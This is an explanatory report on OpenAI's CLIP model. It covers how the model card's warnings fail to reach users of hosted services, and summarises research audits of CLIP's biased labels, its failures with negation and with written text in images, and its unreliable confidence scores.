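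In CLIP's model card, OpenAI warns that the training data over-represent developed countries and younger, male internet users. It also says it does not intend the dataset to be the basis for any commercial or deployed model, yet every product that runs CLIP's weights depends on that dataset.

The front page of OpenAI's CLIP code repository gives installation commands and a working classifier, but the model card is only one of four links at the top. Someone can easily follow the page from start to finish and classify a picture without seeing the model card's warning.

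### What the licence allows

The same repository is under the MIT licence, a widely used software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The main condition is that copies include the copyright and permission notice. The licence also disclaims all warranties, so users have no promise that the software works.

On its page about CLIP, Roboflow tells potential customers that the model is free for commercial use and has no "field-of-use limits", meaning terms that confine a product to certain purposes. This accurately describes the MIT licence, and Roboflow adds that the page is a guide and not legal advice. But the page omits all the exclusions in OpenAI's card, so a customer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had no objection to commercial use. The page also has no test results, and Roboflow says there, "We don't benchmark CLIP".

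Copyright lets the owner of software decide who may copy and adapt it, and a licence gives users that permission, sometimes with conditions. A user who breaks a condition may lose the permission, and the owner can then sue. A model card gives no permission, so a user who ignores it loses none, and nobody has to agree to the card before downloading CLIP. OpenAI could have made the card's exclusions a condition of the licence, but it chose a licence with no conditions about use. "Out of scope" therefore means that OpenAI did not intend the model for a purpose and advises against it, but has not forbidden it.

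The MIT licence on CLIP's code may not cover its weights. Cubert's *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)* (2026), a copy of one version's weights, lists the licence as "unknown". The company points out that OpenAI published the weights through its MIT-licensed repository but made no separate licence statement for them, and that OpenAI's own copies on Hugging Face have no licence tag. Roboflow and other hosts treat the model as MIT-licensed. If Cubert's caution is justified, users have less explicit permission than they think, but the model card still isn't an agreement.

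### Licences that restrict use

Some developers limit how a model can be used through its licence. Open Responsible AI Licences (OpenRAIL) allow free use, including commercial use, except for a list of forbidden purposes, and require users to pass the list on with the model. Google's licence for its Gemma models is similar, and restricts generating pornography, among other things. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) quotes the licence's requirement that anyone who passes on Gemma, or a model derived from it, include a copy of the agreement.

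People who adapt these models often release them under licences that leave out these conditions. Laufer and colleagues collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared the licence of each original with those of the models derived from it. The licences differed in about 48,000 of 320,065 pairs (15%). Most changes went from restrictive or commercial licences to more open ones. Developers who replaced the Gemma licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no comparable limits on use. Laufer and colleagues suggest that some of these changes may violate the original terms, and that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of enforcement. The original conditions may still apply in law, but someone who downloads the adapted model is not told about them.

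Other licences have strict terms that do little about bias. In its open model licence, NVIDIA (2024) makes all of the user's rights depend on full compliance, but it only "encourages" users to take reasonable measures against unintended bias, so that provision is hard to breach. NVIDIA's community model licence generally requires a subscription to the company's enterprise software for production use, which protects the company's revenue but does not protect the people in the pictures.

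A licence that required testing would be difficult to enforce for a downloaded model, because the developer never sees the user's labels or images. A ban on surveillance is easier to enforce, since a surveillance product may be visible from outside. API hosts have more control, because they can require testing in their service terms and suspend customers who don't comply.

### How hosts shorten or drop the warning

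DeepInfra, a company that runs models for customers, charges $0.0005 per second for a version of CLIP for larger images. Users can try the classifier without programming by uploading a picture and typing in labels on its *clip-vit-large-patch14-336* page. DeepInfra states there that the model's intended uses and limitations "are not provided".

OpenAI's own *clip-vit-large-patch14-336* repository on Hugging Face has an automatically generated model card. The card has "More information needed" under intended uses and limitations, and describes the training data as "an unknown dataset". A hidden comment advises the publisher to proofread and complete the text. nazneen proposed an edit, titled *model documentation*, that would have added OpenAI's exclusions and bias results in full, but the draft had faults, including an unfilled placeholder and a citation for an unrelated language-model paper.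 In May 2026, the repository's file history showed that the card had not changed for more than three years and that its last edit had added a sample input.

OpenAI did publish the full card for CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller version that had 23.7 million monthly downloads in July 2026, but DeepInfra's *clip-vit-base-patch32* page gives only a short summary of it. The summary's only cautions are about difficulty with fine-grained classification and "potential biases in certain applications". It omits the card's exclusion of deployed use, and instructions for calling the model from a customer's own software appear directly below it.

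Microsoft gives more detail in the model catalogue of Azure, its cloud service. A December 2024 copy of the catalogue text, *models openai clip vit base patch32*, still lists AI researchers as the primary intended users and links to OpenAI's card. But it omits the card's statements that deployment and surveillance are out of scope and that use should be limited to English. It reports "significant racial and gender disparities" in tests on photographs of faces, but not that the tests involved sorting people into crime-related and animal categories, so a reader might take the disparities for ordinary differences in accuracy. Microsoft's entry for an embeddings service, *models OpenAI CLIP Image Text Embeddings vit base patch32*, has the same omissions.

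Both entries link to sample code to set up an endpoint. rdondera-microsoft (2024) also explained on Microsoft's community site how to deploy CLIP from the catalogue for image search. Microsoft is much more explicit in the catalogue entry *MedImageInsight-onnx*, where it states that the model, which produces embeddings of medical images, is for research and not for diagnosis or for clinical use as it stands.

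NVIDIA's catalogue page for CLIP, last modified in November 2023, describes the model in two sentences and includes none of OpenAI's exclusions. It carries a general notice that outputs may be "inaccurate or indecent" and that by testing the model "you assume the risk of any harm". The notice makes the user responsible without giving any of the information OpenAI had published about what could go wrong. Qualcomm's *OpenAI-Clip* page, for developers who want to run the model on the company's chips, lists image search and content moderation as "applicable scenarios" and has no warning.

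NVIDIA also sells NV-CLIP, which it trained on 700 million images of its own and calls the commercial version of OpenAI's model. NVIDIA recommends it for multimodal search and zero-shot classification. The only test result on the product page is 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet. NVIDIA warns that the model may amplify social biases, for example by associating a gender with a stereotype. NVIDIA's *TAO Commercial Pretrained NV-CLIP Model* lists "None" under measures taken against unwanted bias. NVIDIA refers customers to its licence agreement for restrictions on use.

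LAION, by contrast, kept OpenAI's exclusions for OpenCLIP models that it trained on other data. The *Model Card for CLIP ViT-bigG/14* on Hugging Face describes the model's uses "as per" OpenAI's card. A copy of LAION's text on AlphaNeural, another model-listing site, puts any deployed use out of scope. It also lists zero-shot classification and image retrieval as direct uses, and the licence is again MIT.

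| Document | Intended use | Bias tests and warnings | Who must test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, CLIP | Research; no deployed use | Reports tests by race, gender and age | Researchers, before any deployment |
| LAION, OpenCLIP | Classification and retrieval, but no deployed use | Refers to OpenAI's paper and LAION's writing on its dataset | The user, under OpenAI's wording |
| Microsoft Azure, CLIP embeddings | AI researchers; retrieval | Summarises OpenAI's results | Not stated |
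| DeepInfra, CLIP ViT-B/32 | "Various computer vision tasks" | Mentions "potential biases" | Not stated |
| NVIDIA, NV-CLIP | Search, classification and other vision tasks | Warns of stereotypes; gives only ImageNet accuracy | Developers, with their "supporting model team" |

The commercial services in the table are the easiest for a person without machine-learning training to use, but none of them passes on OpenAI's advice to test a fixed list of labels. NVIDIA comes closest by asking developers to make sure that the model suits their industry and purpose. However, it assumes that they have a model team, which a small shop does not have.

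### How complete model cards are

OpenAI's card for CLIP is much more thorough than most. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 had a card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Keyword searches found a training section in 74.3% of the cards but a limitations section in only 17.4%. About one in nine of the limitations sections (about 2% of all cards) contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not for production use.

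Popular models have better cards. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a limitations section, and 89.2% of those sections included a disclaimer. Liang and colleagues think this reflects how easily anyone can deploy a model from Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 66,909 models, found that popular models also had longer cards.

Estimates of how many cards state what a model should not be used for vary widely:

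- *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found such a statement in 32% of the documents it examined, and some discussion of bias or ethics in 35%. Its sample included company websites and GitHub, where the cards tended to be fuller than on Hugging Face.
- *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), based on manual inspection of cards on Hugging Face, found out-of-scope uses missing from 99% and bias, risks and limitations missing from 96%.
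- Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, put both out-of-scope uses and bias at about 60% of 100 Hugging Face cards.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from which cards the researchers chose and what they counted. Mamirov and colleagues counted a topic as present even if the card mentioned it only superficially, and they found that superficial mentions of bias were common. Their figure for out-of-scope uses is also uncertain, because they discuss it among topics that appeared in fewer than half of the cards. They found usage information under 97 different headings, so even a careful reader may not know where to look.

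Many model card warnings are copied from other cards. *RiskRAG* (Pooja S. B., 2025) reports that 14% of 450,000 model cards mentioned risks, and that 96% of those copied their text from a small set of cards, which leaves only about 2,500 with risk text of their own. The CLIP card is among those copied. For example, a proposed edit to the card of PLIP, a CLIP-style model for pathology, repeats the CLIP card's sections on intended and out-of-scope use. Copying can preserve a useful warning, as it did at LAION, but the CLIP warning is based on tests of OpenAI's model on photographs of faces, which don't show how a pathology model fails on tissue samples.

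Warnings also get lost when people adapt models. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of the models on Hugging Face, well above the share in 2022, but an adapted model's card was on average about half as long as the original's. About 30% of the adapted models had cards whose wording indicates that they were generated automatically. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper, argues that documentation serves the people who build models better than those who later evaluate and govern them.

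### Whether anyone reads them

Much less is known about how people use model cards than about what the cards contain. One of the specialists interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) wondered how many people would read a whole card in advance when they were "actually on the job", since some only turn to documentation after running into a problem. The person running the software may never recognise biased output as a problem. The same specialist thought that people without machine-learning training "don't necessarily know what they're looking out for". These remarks are a specialist's opinions, not observations of what users did.

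Liang and colleagues tested whether adding model cards increased downloads. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Downloads of the first batch of 26 models rose by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group, though that period included the Thanksgiving holiday, which may have hidden an effect. Downloads of the second batch of 16 rose by 29%. Even that rise would only suggest that documentation attracts users, and it doesn't show whether anyone read about the limitations or tested the model as a result.

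A different format may get more attention. Pooja S. B. and colleagues built RiskRAG, which draws on existing model cards and 600 real incidents to draft a risk report for a model, organised by how the reader might use the model. They tested it with 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals, and report that it led participants to choose models for a given application more carefully. The designers and media professionals resemble Berg and colleagues' non-technical users more than the participants in most documentation studies do. But they were in a study about choosing models, and someone with a deadline might not open the report.

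### A proper warning or a disclaimer

There is a good case for taking the CLIP card at face value. OpenAI described what it had tested, reported results that reflected badly on its own model, and explained why those results made further testing necessary. Most developers on Hugging Face do none of this. The warning was also specific enough to act on, since a deployer could follow the card's main advice by fixing a list of labels and testing it on their own pictures. OpenAI also had no obvious need for the card as legal protection, because the MIT licence already disclaimed all warranties.

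The less charitable reading is that OpenAI knew people would deploy CLIP and made them responsible for the consequences. It released the weights publicly, under terms that let people sell products built on the model, and put its reservations in a document that users didn't have to read. The advice to test is addressed to researchers, who were the readers most likely to test anyway. Customers of DeepInfra or Roboflow may never learn that the advice exists.

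The card's wording supports the first reading, and the way it reaches users supports the second. None of these documents state OpenAI's motives, but the motives matter less than the result, since the card works as a warning only for people who go looking for it. A restrictive licence might have discouraged large companies with lawyers, but it would probably have done little for a shop manager using a hosted form, who is no more likely to read a licence than a model card. Hosts could reach that person more directly with a sentence beside the label box telling users to check the results on their own pictures first.

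## Experiments on what happens when users choose the labels

OpenAI's advice to test a fixed list of labels came from its own experiments. Its researchers typed in labels, ran pictures through CLIP and looked at the results, as any user can. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021), which introduced CLIP, and *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger et al., 2021), a shorter paper on the model's risks, report largely the same tests.

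### Animal and crime labels for faces

The best-known test used 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces designed to balance race, gender and age. Agarwal and colleagues gave CLIP ViT-L/14 a list of 21 labels. Fourteen of them combined one of FairFace's seven race categories with one of its two genders, so the list had an appropriate label for every face. The other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". They wanted to see whether CLIP would assign the demeaning labels to some groups more often than others.

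CLIP gave 4.9% of the faces a non-human label. The rate was about 14% for Black faces and under 8% for every other group. The pattern was different for crime-related labels.

| FairFace category | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
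| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

White and Indian faces received crime-related labels most often, a finding that retellings of the study often omit. A reader of only Microsoft's summary might assume that both kinds of label were applied mainly to Black faces. Men received crime-related labels more often than women (16.5% versus 9.8%).

Neither paper explains the high rate for White faces. The harmless labels on the list may fit those faces poorly. In a separate test, Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP gave the correct race for 58.3% of White faces, compared with 91.3% of all other faces. People who write captions rarely mention that someone is White, so a label for a White man may match his photograph weakly, making CLIP more likely to choose "criminal" instead. If this guess is right, a group's rate of harmful labels depends partly on how well the harmless labels describe that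 group.

People under 20 had the highest rates of non-human and crime-related labels, at about 14% and 18% respectively. The researchers therefore added the label "child" and ran the test again. The table shows the share of faces that received any of the seven harmful labels.

| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
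| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding the label "child" cut the rate at which photographs of children aged three to nine were given labels such as "thief" by almost nine-tenths, but barely changed the rate for adults. The original list had no label for age, so a photograph of a seven-year-old could match "thief" slightly better than any of the race and gender labels. "Child" was a better match. The photograph still matched "thief" as well as before, so a user who later removed "child" from the list would get the old results back.

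### Thresholds and names

Some products show every label that scores above a threshold instead of only the best one. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with photographs of members of Congress and a list of 300 occupations. At a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

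If 300 labels shared 100% equally, each would get 0.33%, so a threshold of 0.5% lets in labels that fit the picture only a little better than average. The 0.5% and 4% thresholds are also closer than they look, because at CLIP's usual multiplier of 100, a label at 4% has a cosine similarity only about 0.02 higher than one at 0.5%. Someone who lowers the threshold because the tool is missing things may not expect such a small change to bring in stereotypes.

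Some differences between men and women remained even at a high threshold. The second list combined all the labels that image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same photographs. With this list, CLIP attached "brown hair" and "blonde" significantly more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. It attached only four occupations more often to women: "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge". When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5%, CLIP also attached "suit" and "tie" more often to men, while "executive" now appeared for both.

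Users can also choose people's names as labels. On a set of celebrity photographs, CLIP picked the right name 59.2% of the time from a list of 100, and 43.3% of the time from a list of 1,000. Guessing would have scored 1% and 0.1%. CLIP had learned the names from captions on the web, although OpenAI had not set out to build a face-recognition system. It did worse than specialised services such as Google's. The rate is probably far lower for private individuals, who have few captioned photographs online, but Radford and colleagues expected more powerful models to need fewer pictures of each person.

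### Longer lists and closer labels

The drop between 100 names and 1,000 is an example of a general problem, which is that CLIP tends to become less accurate as the list of labels grows. In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022), Ren, Li and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories form 20 groups of five. When an older version of CLIP had to choose only among the five labels in a picture's own group, its average accuracy was 68.3%. They then added the other groups one at a time, along with their pictures, until the list held all 100 labels. Accuracy averaged 55.4% over these steps. With a better image encoder, ViT-B/16, the corresponding averages were 79.7% and 72.6%. On two selections of ImageNet categories, the CLIP models lost 1.6 to 3.6 points.

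A second experiment kept the pictures the same and lengthened the list of labels. CLIP ViT-B/32 classified 81.2% of insect pictures correctly when choosing among five insect labels, but 57.0% after the researchers added the labels of the other 19 groups. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point for flowers and by 21 points for medium-sized mammals, so a user can't apply one correction to every task.

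The software picks the label with the highest score, so an extra label that fits none of the pictures can take pictures away from the correct label but can't correct a wrong answer. "Child" helped in OpenAI's test because it described some of the pictures. The correct label usually has only a small lead. Ren and colleagues found that a picture and its correct label had an average similarity of 0.26, and that the median gap between the correct label and the best wrong one was 0.005. At the usual multiplier, a gap of 0.005 splits the probability between two labels about 62% to 38%.

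They also searched a large dictionary for the words that reduced accuracy most when added as labels. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" (the horse family) to the labels for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories of animals and vehicles, cut accuracy by 52.7 points. No ordinary user would add these three words. The search chose them by testing their effect rather than by their meaning, and a person reading the list would have had trouble predicting which words would do the most damage.

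Similar labels cause errors even on a short list. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on 515 images from surveillance cameras, giving it at least six captions to choose from. It chose correctly 91.8% of the time. They then added a caption close to the right one, such as "parking lot with red car" for a car park with a white car. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP picked the close caption 40.7% of the time, which accounts for the whole drop. Its results were near random when it had to tell whether a small feature was present, such as a person standing in the corner. A camera owner who had tested only "car park" against "school campus" would have seen good results and no sign of either problem.

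### Pictures that fit none of the labels

In the invented fox example, CLIP gave "dog" 88% because "fox" was not on the list. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues tested this on six models and 50,000 ImageNet pictures in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024). They ran each picture twice, first with all 1,000 category names and then with the correct name removed. CLIP got 31,023 pictures right with the full list. When the correct name was missing, it still gave all 50,000 pictures a label, even though every available label was wrong.

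That was bound to happen because the software always picks an answer. The experiment tested whether low scores would reveal the wrong answers, and to some extent they did. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher percentage than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time. For the raw cosine similarities, which Roboflow's comparison endpoint returns, the figure was 72%.

Neither is good enough for a reliable cut-off. A threshold low enough to keep 95% of CLIP's right answers would also accept about 34,000 of the 50,000 wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted answers would be wrong. For 95% of the accepted answers to be right, a user could keep only 3.4% of CLIP's right answers. LanguageBind, the best of the six models, would have kept 11.1%. The correct label was missing from half of the tests in the experiment. A user whose list covers nearly everything would do better, but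 somebody has to look at the pictures to check the list's coverage.

Miller and colleagues also added 2,500 meaningless strings, such as "braxl", to the list of labels and treated a picture as unknown if it matched one of them best. CLIP's wrong answers fell from 50,000 to about 35,000, but its accuracy with the full list fell from 62.1% to 57.3%. ImageBind, another model, made fewer than half as many wrong answers as before, but its accuracy fell by 8.4 points. Adding more real category names did not solve the problem either, since it also lowered accuracy.

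For these reasons, CLIP's percentages are a poor guide to how often it is right. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. CLIP can't be calibrated for every list of labels, because adding or removing a label changes its percentages for the same picture. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier at 100 because higher values made training unstable, not to make the percentages match CLIP's accuracy. A user could calibrate the percentages for one fixed list, but would need labelled pictures to do it.

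### Labels that say "no"

A site manager who wants to find workers without helmets might type the labels "a worker wearing a helmet" and "a worker with no helmet". Both are clear to a person, but CLIP barely distinguishes them because both mention a worker and a helmet.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark that tests how well models handle negation, as in the paper's example of a safety search, "construction sites with no barriers". In one part of the benchmark, the model is given a picture and four captions that differ in what they affirm or deny, and has to choose the true one. Guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's CLIP scored 39% on pictures from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, which was the highest score in a comparison of five CLIP models on the benchmark's image and video questions.

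On VOC2007, another set of everyday pictures, CLIP got 82% of questions right when the correct answer described what was in the picture, but only 3% when it described what was missing, which is much worse than guessing. For a picture of a cat, the correct answer might be "This image does not include a dog", and one of the wrong answers "This image does not include a cat". CLIP tends to choose that wrong answer because it mentions the animal in the picture.

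Medical models had the same weakness. Alhamoud and colleagues tested two of them, BioMedCLIP and CONCH, on chest X-rays. They first asked the models which of two conditions an X-ray showed, then whether or not an X-ray showed lung opacity. The models' performance dropped by 15.8% and 33.2% on the second question.

CLIP does better on an easier test in *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (2024), which gave models a true caption and a negated one. CLIP preferred the true caption 66.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The word "not" therefore has some effect on the embedding, but far too little for a safety check to rely on.

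The cause may lie in the use of a single similarity score. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, set out the argument with a simplified model in which each picture's embedding contains some amount of each visible thing. Take two photographs of the same worker, one bareheaded and one in a helmet. Let $\alpha$ be the amount of "helmet" in the second picture and $\beta$ the weight that the typed label gives to "helmet". The difference between the two scores is then

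$$s_{\text{bare}}-s_{\text{helmet}}=-\alpha\beta$$

Since $\alpha$ is positive, the bareheaded picture scores higher only if $\beta$ is negative, meaning that a visible helmet lowers a picture's score for the label. But training mostly does nothing to make $\beta$ negative. The pictures that match "a worker with no helmet" contain no helmet, so pulling them closer to their captions does not raise or lower $\beta$. The proof covers only this half of the training. Kim and colleagues argue that the other half, which pushes mismatched pairs apart, would at best teach the model a general reaction to the word "without". Their assumptions are idealised, but the conclusion agrees with the test results.

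Their remedy is to score the unwanted object separately. Software picks "helmet" out of the query, checks how strongly the picture matches it, and subtracts a penalty. This raised CLIP ViT-L/14's score on NegBench's COCO questions from 25.4% to 79.6% without retraining. A programmer could build this step into a product, but someone typing labels into a hosted form can't add it. They could instead try the label "a bareheaded worker", which names something visible, and test it on some pictures.

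### Words inside the picture

A written word in an image can also affect CLIP's label more than the object next to it. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed hundreds of kinds of everyday object next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside a note that reads "taxi". The model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. CLIP ViT-L/14 chose correctly 99% of the time when the writing was covered, but only 40% of the time when it was visible. Across 99 models, visible writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points, and larger notes lowered it more.

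The test is harsh in one respect, because the misleading word was always one of only two labels. A note that reads "taxi" should do less harm if the user's list contains nothing like a taxi. But shop signs, packaging, T-shirts and memes all carry words, and some will match a label by chance. Someone trying to get a picture past a moderation filter can also deliberately add misleading words by hand.

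CLIP probably learned to read because so many captions repeat what is written in the picture. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software over LAION-2B, a dataset of two billion image-text pairs that its makers had filtered with CLIP. More than half of the images contained text, and about 15% of all caption words also appeared in their pictures, or 30% allowing for misread letters. When the researchers erased the text from pictures, the average similarity between picture and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing random patches instead lowered it only to 0.326.

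Models trained on data filtered with CLIP may inherit its tendency to be misled by words in pictures. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models of the same design trained on different selections from DataComp's CommonPool. The model trained on unfiltered data was right on 88.7% of the pictures with notes, while the one trained on pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP was right on 71.2%. Part of this gap could instead arise because the model trained on unfiltered data is worse at reading, which would also make it harder to mislead with words.

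Researchers have found ways to weaken the effect after a model has been trained. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a method that suppresses the parts of CLIP that respond to written words, and reports very little loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an API customer would depend on the host to apply it.

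### Wording and language

A user who gets bad results will probably reword the labels first, and this often helps. *CHiLS* (2023), a paper on a related method, cites OpenAI's finding that CLIP does significantly better when the class name is in a sentence that resembles a caption, because it learned from captions. Another common technique is to average the embeddings of several differently worded sentences for each label. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Ren and colleagues, averaging raised CLIP ViT-B/32 from 69.6% to 70.3% as the list grew, and made no difference to ViT-B/16.

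Wording helps less when several labels are true at once. *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick, 2022) describes a picture in which "building" names the object, "stand" names the action, and "note" is a word that appears in the scene. All three labels are correct, but CLIP ranks "stand" highest. The researchers collected many pictures with two correct labels of different kinds. CLIP strongly favoured one label for most of these pictures, and the researchers could not predict which. It sometimes favoured the label for a few small words in a large scene, or for a minor object when the action was obvious.

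Adding phrases to specify the kind of answer wanted, such as "This is a photo of text that reads", had inconsistent results. When an object label competed with an action label, the phrases for actions increased the number of action answers by 29.6%, but the phrases for objects reduced the number of object answers by 37.5%. Making labels more explicit could therefore make a classifier worse. The wording of a label doesn't change the image's embedding, so it can't add information about the object that the embedding lacks.

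The evidence on labels in other languages concerns CLIP's training data more than its errors. To collect CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs, OpenAI searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries. Radford and colleagues explain that they started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, then added common two-word phrases, the titles of popular Wikipedia articles and entries from WordNet, an English dictionary database. Text in another language was included only if it contained one of these queries. OpenAI did not measure how much accuracy a user loses by typing labels in Polish or Swahili, but the low pass rates that Hong and colleagues found for non-English captions in the DataComp filter suggest that the loss is large.

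### What newer models have improved

SigLIP and SigLIP 2 do much better than OpenAI's CLIP on some of these tests and no better on others.

| Test | OpenAI's CLIP | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Object beside a misleading note, two labels | 40% (ViT-L/14) | 81% (SigLIP) |
| ImageNet picture, 1,000 labels | 62% | 76% (SigLIP) |
| Right answers among those above a threshold, half the tests lacking the correct label | 46% | 52% (SigLIP) |
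| True caption among four, with negation | 25% (ViT-L/14) | 24% (SigLIP 2) |

The clearest progress is in resisting misleading text in images, although a SigLIP model still got about one in five pictures with misleading notes wrong. Westerhoff and colleagues found no link between a model's size and its resistance to these notes. The strongest general assistants of the time did better than SigLIP, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 96.8% with the notes present, but about half of the assistant-type models in the main comparison did worse than SigLIP. For other languages, developers have changed the training data, which covers 109 languages in SigLIP 2.

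Downloadable models have hardly improved at handling negation. Kim and colleagues tested nine, including three versions of SigLIP 2, and all scored between about 24% and 32% on the COCO questions. They measured 24.4% for the small CLIP model that Alhamoud and colleagues had measured at 39.2%. The difference is unexplained, but both scores are too low to be usable. In the NegBench study, retraining that CLIP model on millions of captions with negations raised its score to 54.4%. *HANCLIP* (2026) also reports consistent gains from a new training method, though the gains were smaller on purely negative captions than on captions that mention both something present and something absent.

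These improvements reach only the users who change models, and many downloads are still of CLIP ViT-L/14.

### Whether anyone would use such labels

One objection to OpenAI's face test is that it was artificial, because nobody sorting portraits would offer "gorilla" as a label, and a model that has to choose from a list of odd labels will sometimes choose an odd one. On this view, the harm comes from misusing the model.

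Agarwal and colleagues write that "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result". Radford and colleagues give the example of a department store using CLIP to identify shoplifters. An API that allows arbitrary text accepts both "criminal" and "cat" as labels and returns a score in the same format for each. Building an older kind of classifier would have required collecting labelled photographs of criminals, which might have given someone time to reconsider.

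The seven labels also differ in how far-fetched they are. A user might well type "suspicious person" into a security-camera program that offers alerts by description, as Frigate does with its triggers. A list written for other pictures could attach "gorilla" to a human face. A zoo that sorts its photo archive with the labels "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "elephant" and "giraffe" will also run it on pictures of visitors, and every visitor will be labeled as an animal. The Congress test found gender stereotypes with an ordinary list of jobs.

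This shows that the harm is possible in practice, but not how common it is. The 14% rate is for Black faces in FairFace, with one version of CLIP and one list of 21 labels. On the zoo's list, which has no label for people, the rate would be 100% for everyone. On a list that included "visitor", it might be close to zero, or it might still differ by race. The effect of adding "child" is the best reason not to apply a percentage from one list to another. OpenAI's researchers described their tests as "not comprehensive" and meant them to prompt further study.

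The other experiments have similar limits. CIFAR's pictures are tiny, the sticky notes were meant to mislead, and a language model helped write NegBench's captions. Users' real label lists may be easier than these, or they may combine several problems at once, as "worker with no helmet" would on a building site covered in safety signs. API hosts could find out because they receive their customers' labels, but the researchers behind these experiments all had to make up their own labels.

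## Audits of unmodified models: harmful labels and unequal accuracy

OpenAI tested its own model on faces. Since then, outside researchers have run released CLIP-style models on other collections of pictures and compared the results for different groups of people. Most of these audits used the model unmodified, so they tested what an ordinary user gets. Unlike an ordinary user, the researchers had pictures with known answers, usually with a record of who was in each picture or who had taken it.

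Some audits count demeaning labels. Others count ordinary mistakes, such as failing to recognise a necktie or a cane, and check whether the model makes more of them for one group than for another.

### Harmful labels in Meta's video study

In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of OpenAI's CLIP, along with BLIP-2, a later model also trained to write captions. They used faces from Casual Conversations, a collection of videos that Meta made with consenting participants. Its second version has 5,567 participants from seven countries, who stated their own age and gender. The researchers cropped the videos to the faces, which gave 26,358 items.

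The labels were ImageNet's 1,000 categories plus "people" and "face". Twenty counted as harmful: eighteen kinds of ape and monkey, plus "pig" and "cockroach". Hazirbas and colleagues called the result for a face harmful if at least three of its five highest-scoring labels were among those twenty.

| Group | CLIP | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Darkest skin tone | 72.9% | 44.5% |
| Lightest skin tone | 21.6% | 6.7% |
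| Cisgender women | 57.5% | 33.6% |
| Cisgender men | 27.5% | 45.7% |
| Non-binary and transgender people | 39.8% | 46.1% |

These rates are far above the 4.9% of faces that got a non-human label in OpenAI's test, but much of the difference comes from how the tests were designed. OpenAI's list had a suitable label for every face, and only the top label counted. Meta's list had only two labels for people, so at least three of any top five had to be for something else. A face could count as harmfully labelled even if "people" came first and "face" second. Few of ImageNet's other categories suit a close-up of a face, and monkeys fit better than most because they have faces. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a product would perform if it showed only the best label or if its list described people properly.

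The gap between skin tones is harder to dismiss because every face was tested against the same 1,002 labels. For 245 people, every video produced a harmful result, which poor lighting or awkward framing is less likely to explain, though they could explain some of the other bad results.

Face masks sharply reduced the rate of harmful labels in all the models. Hazirbas and colleagues suggest that the models rely on the mouth and nose when choosing these labels. Another possible explanation is that ImageNet has several categories for masks. A masked face matches those categories well, so they could displace the monkey labels from the top five, much as "child" displaced "thief" in OpenAI's test.

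Hazirbas and colleagues report that the models were four to seven times as likely to apply harmful labels to people with darker skin as to people with lighter skin. The ratio is closer to three and a half for CLIP and just under seven for BLIP-2, so they conclude that BLIP-2's disparity is about twice as bad, despite its better scores on standard benchmarks. But BLIP-2's gap in percentage points is smaller (38 points, against 51 for CLIP), and it is less likely than CLIP to give a dark-skinned person a harmful label. The four underlying rates, one for each model and skin-tone group, are more useful for choosing between the models than either the ratios or the gaps.

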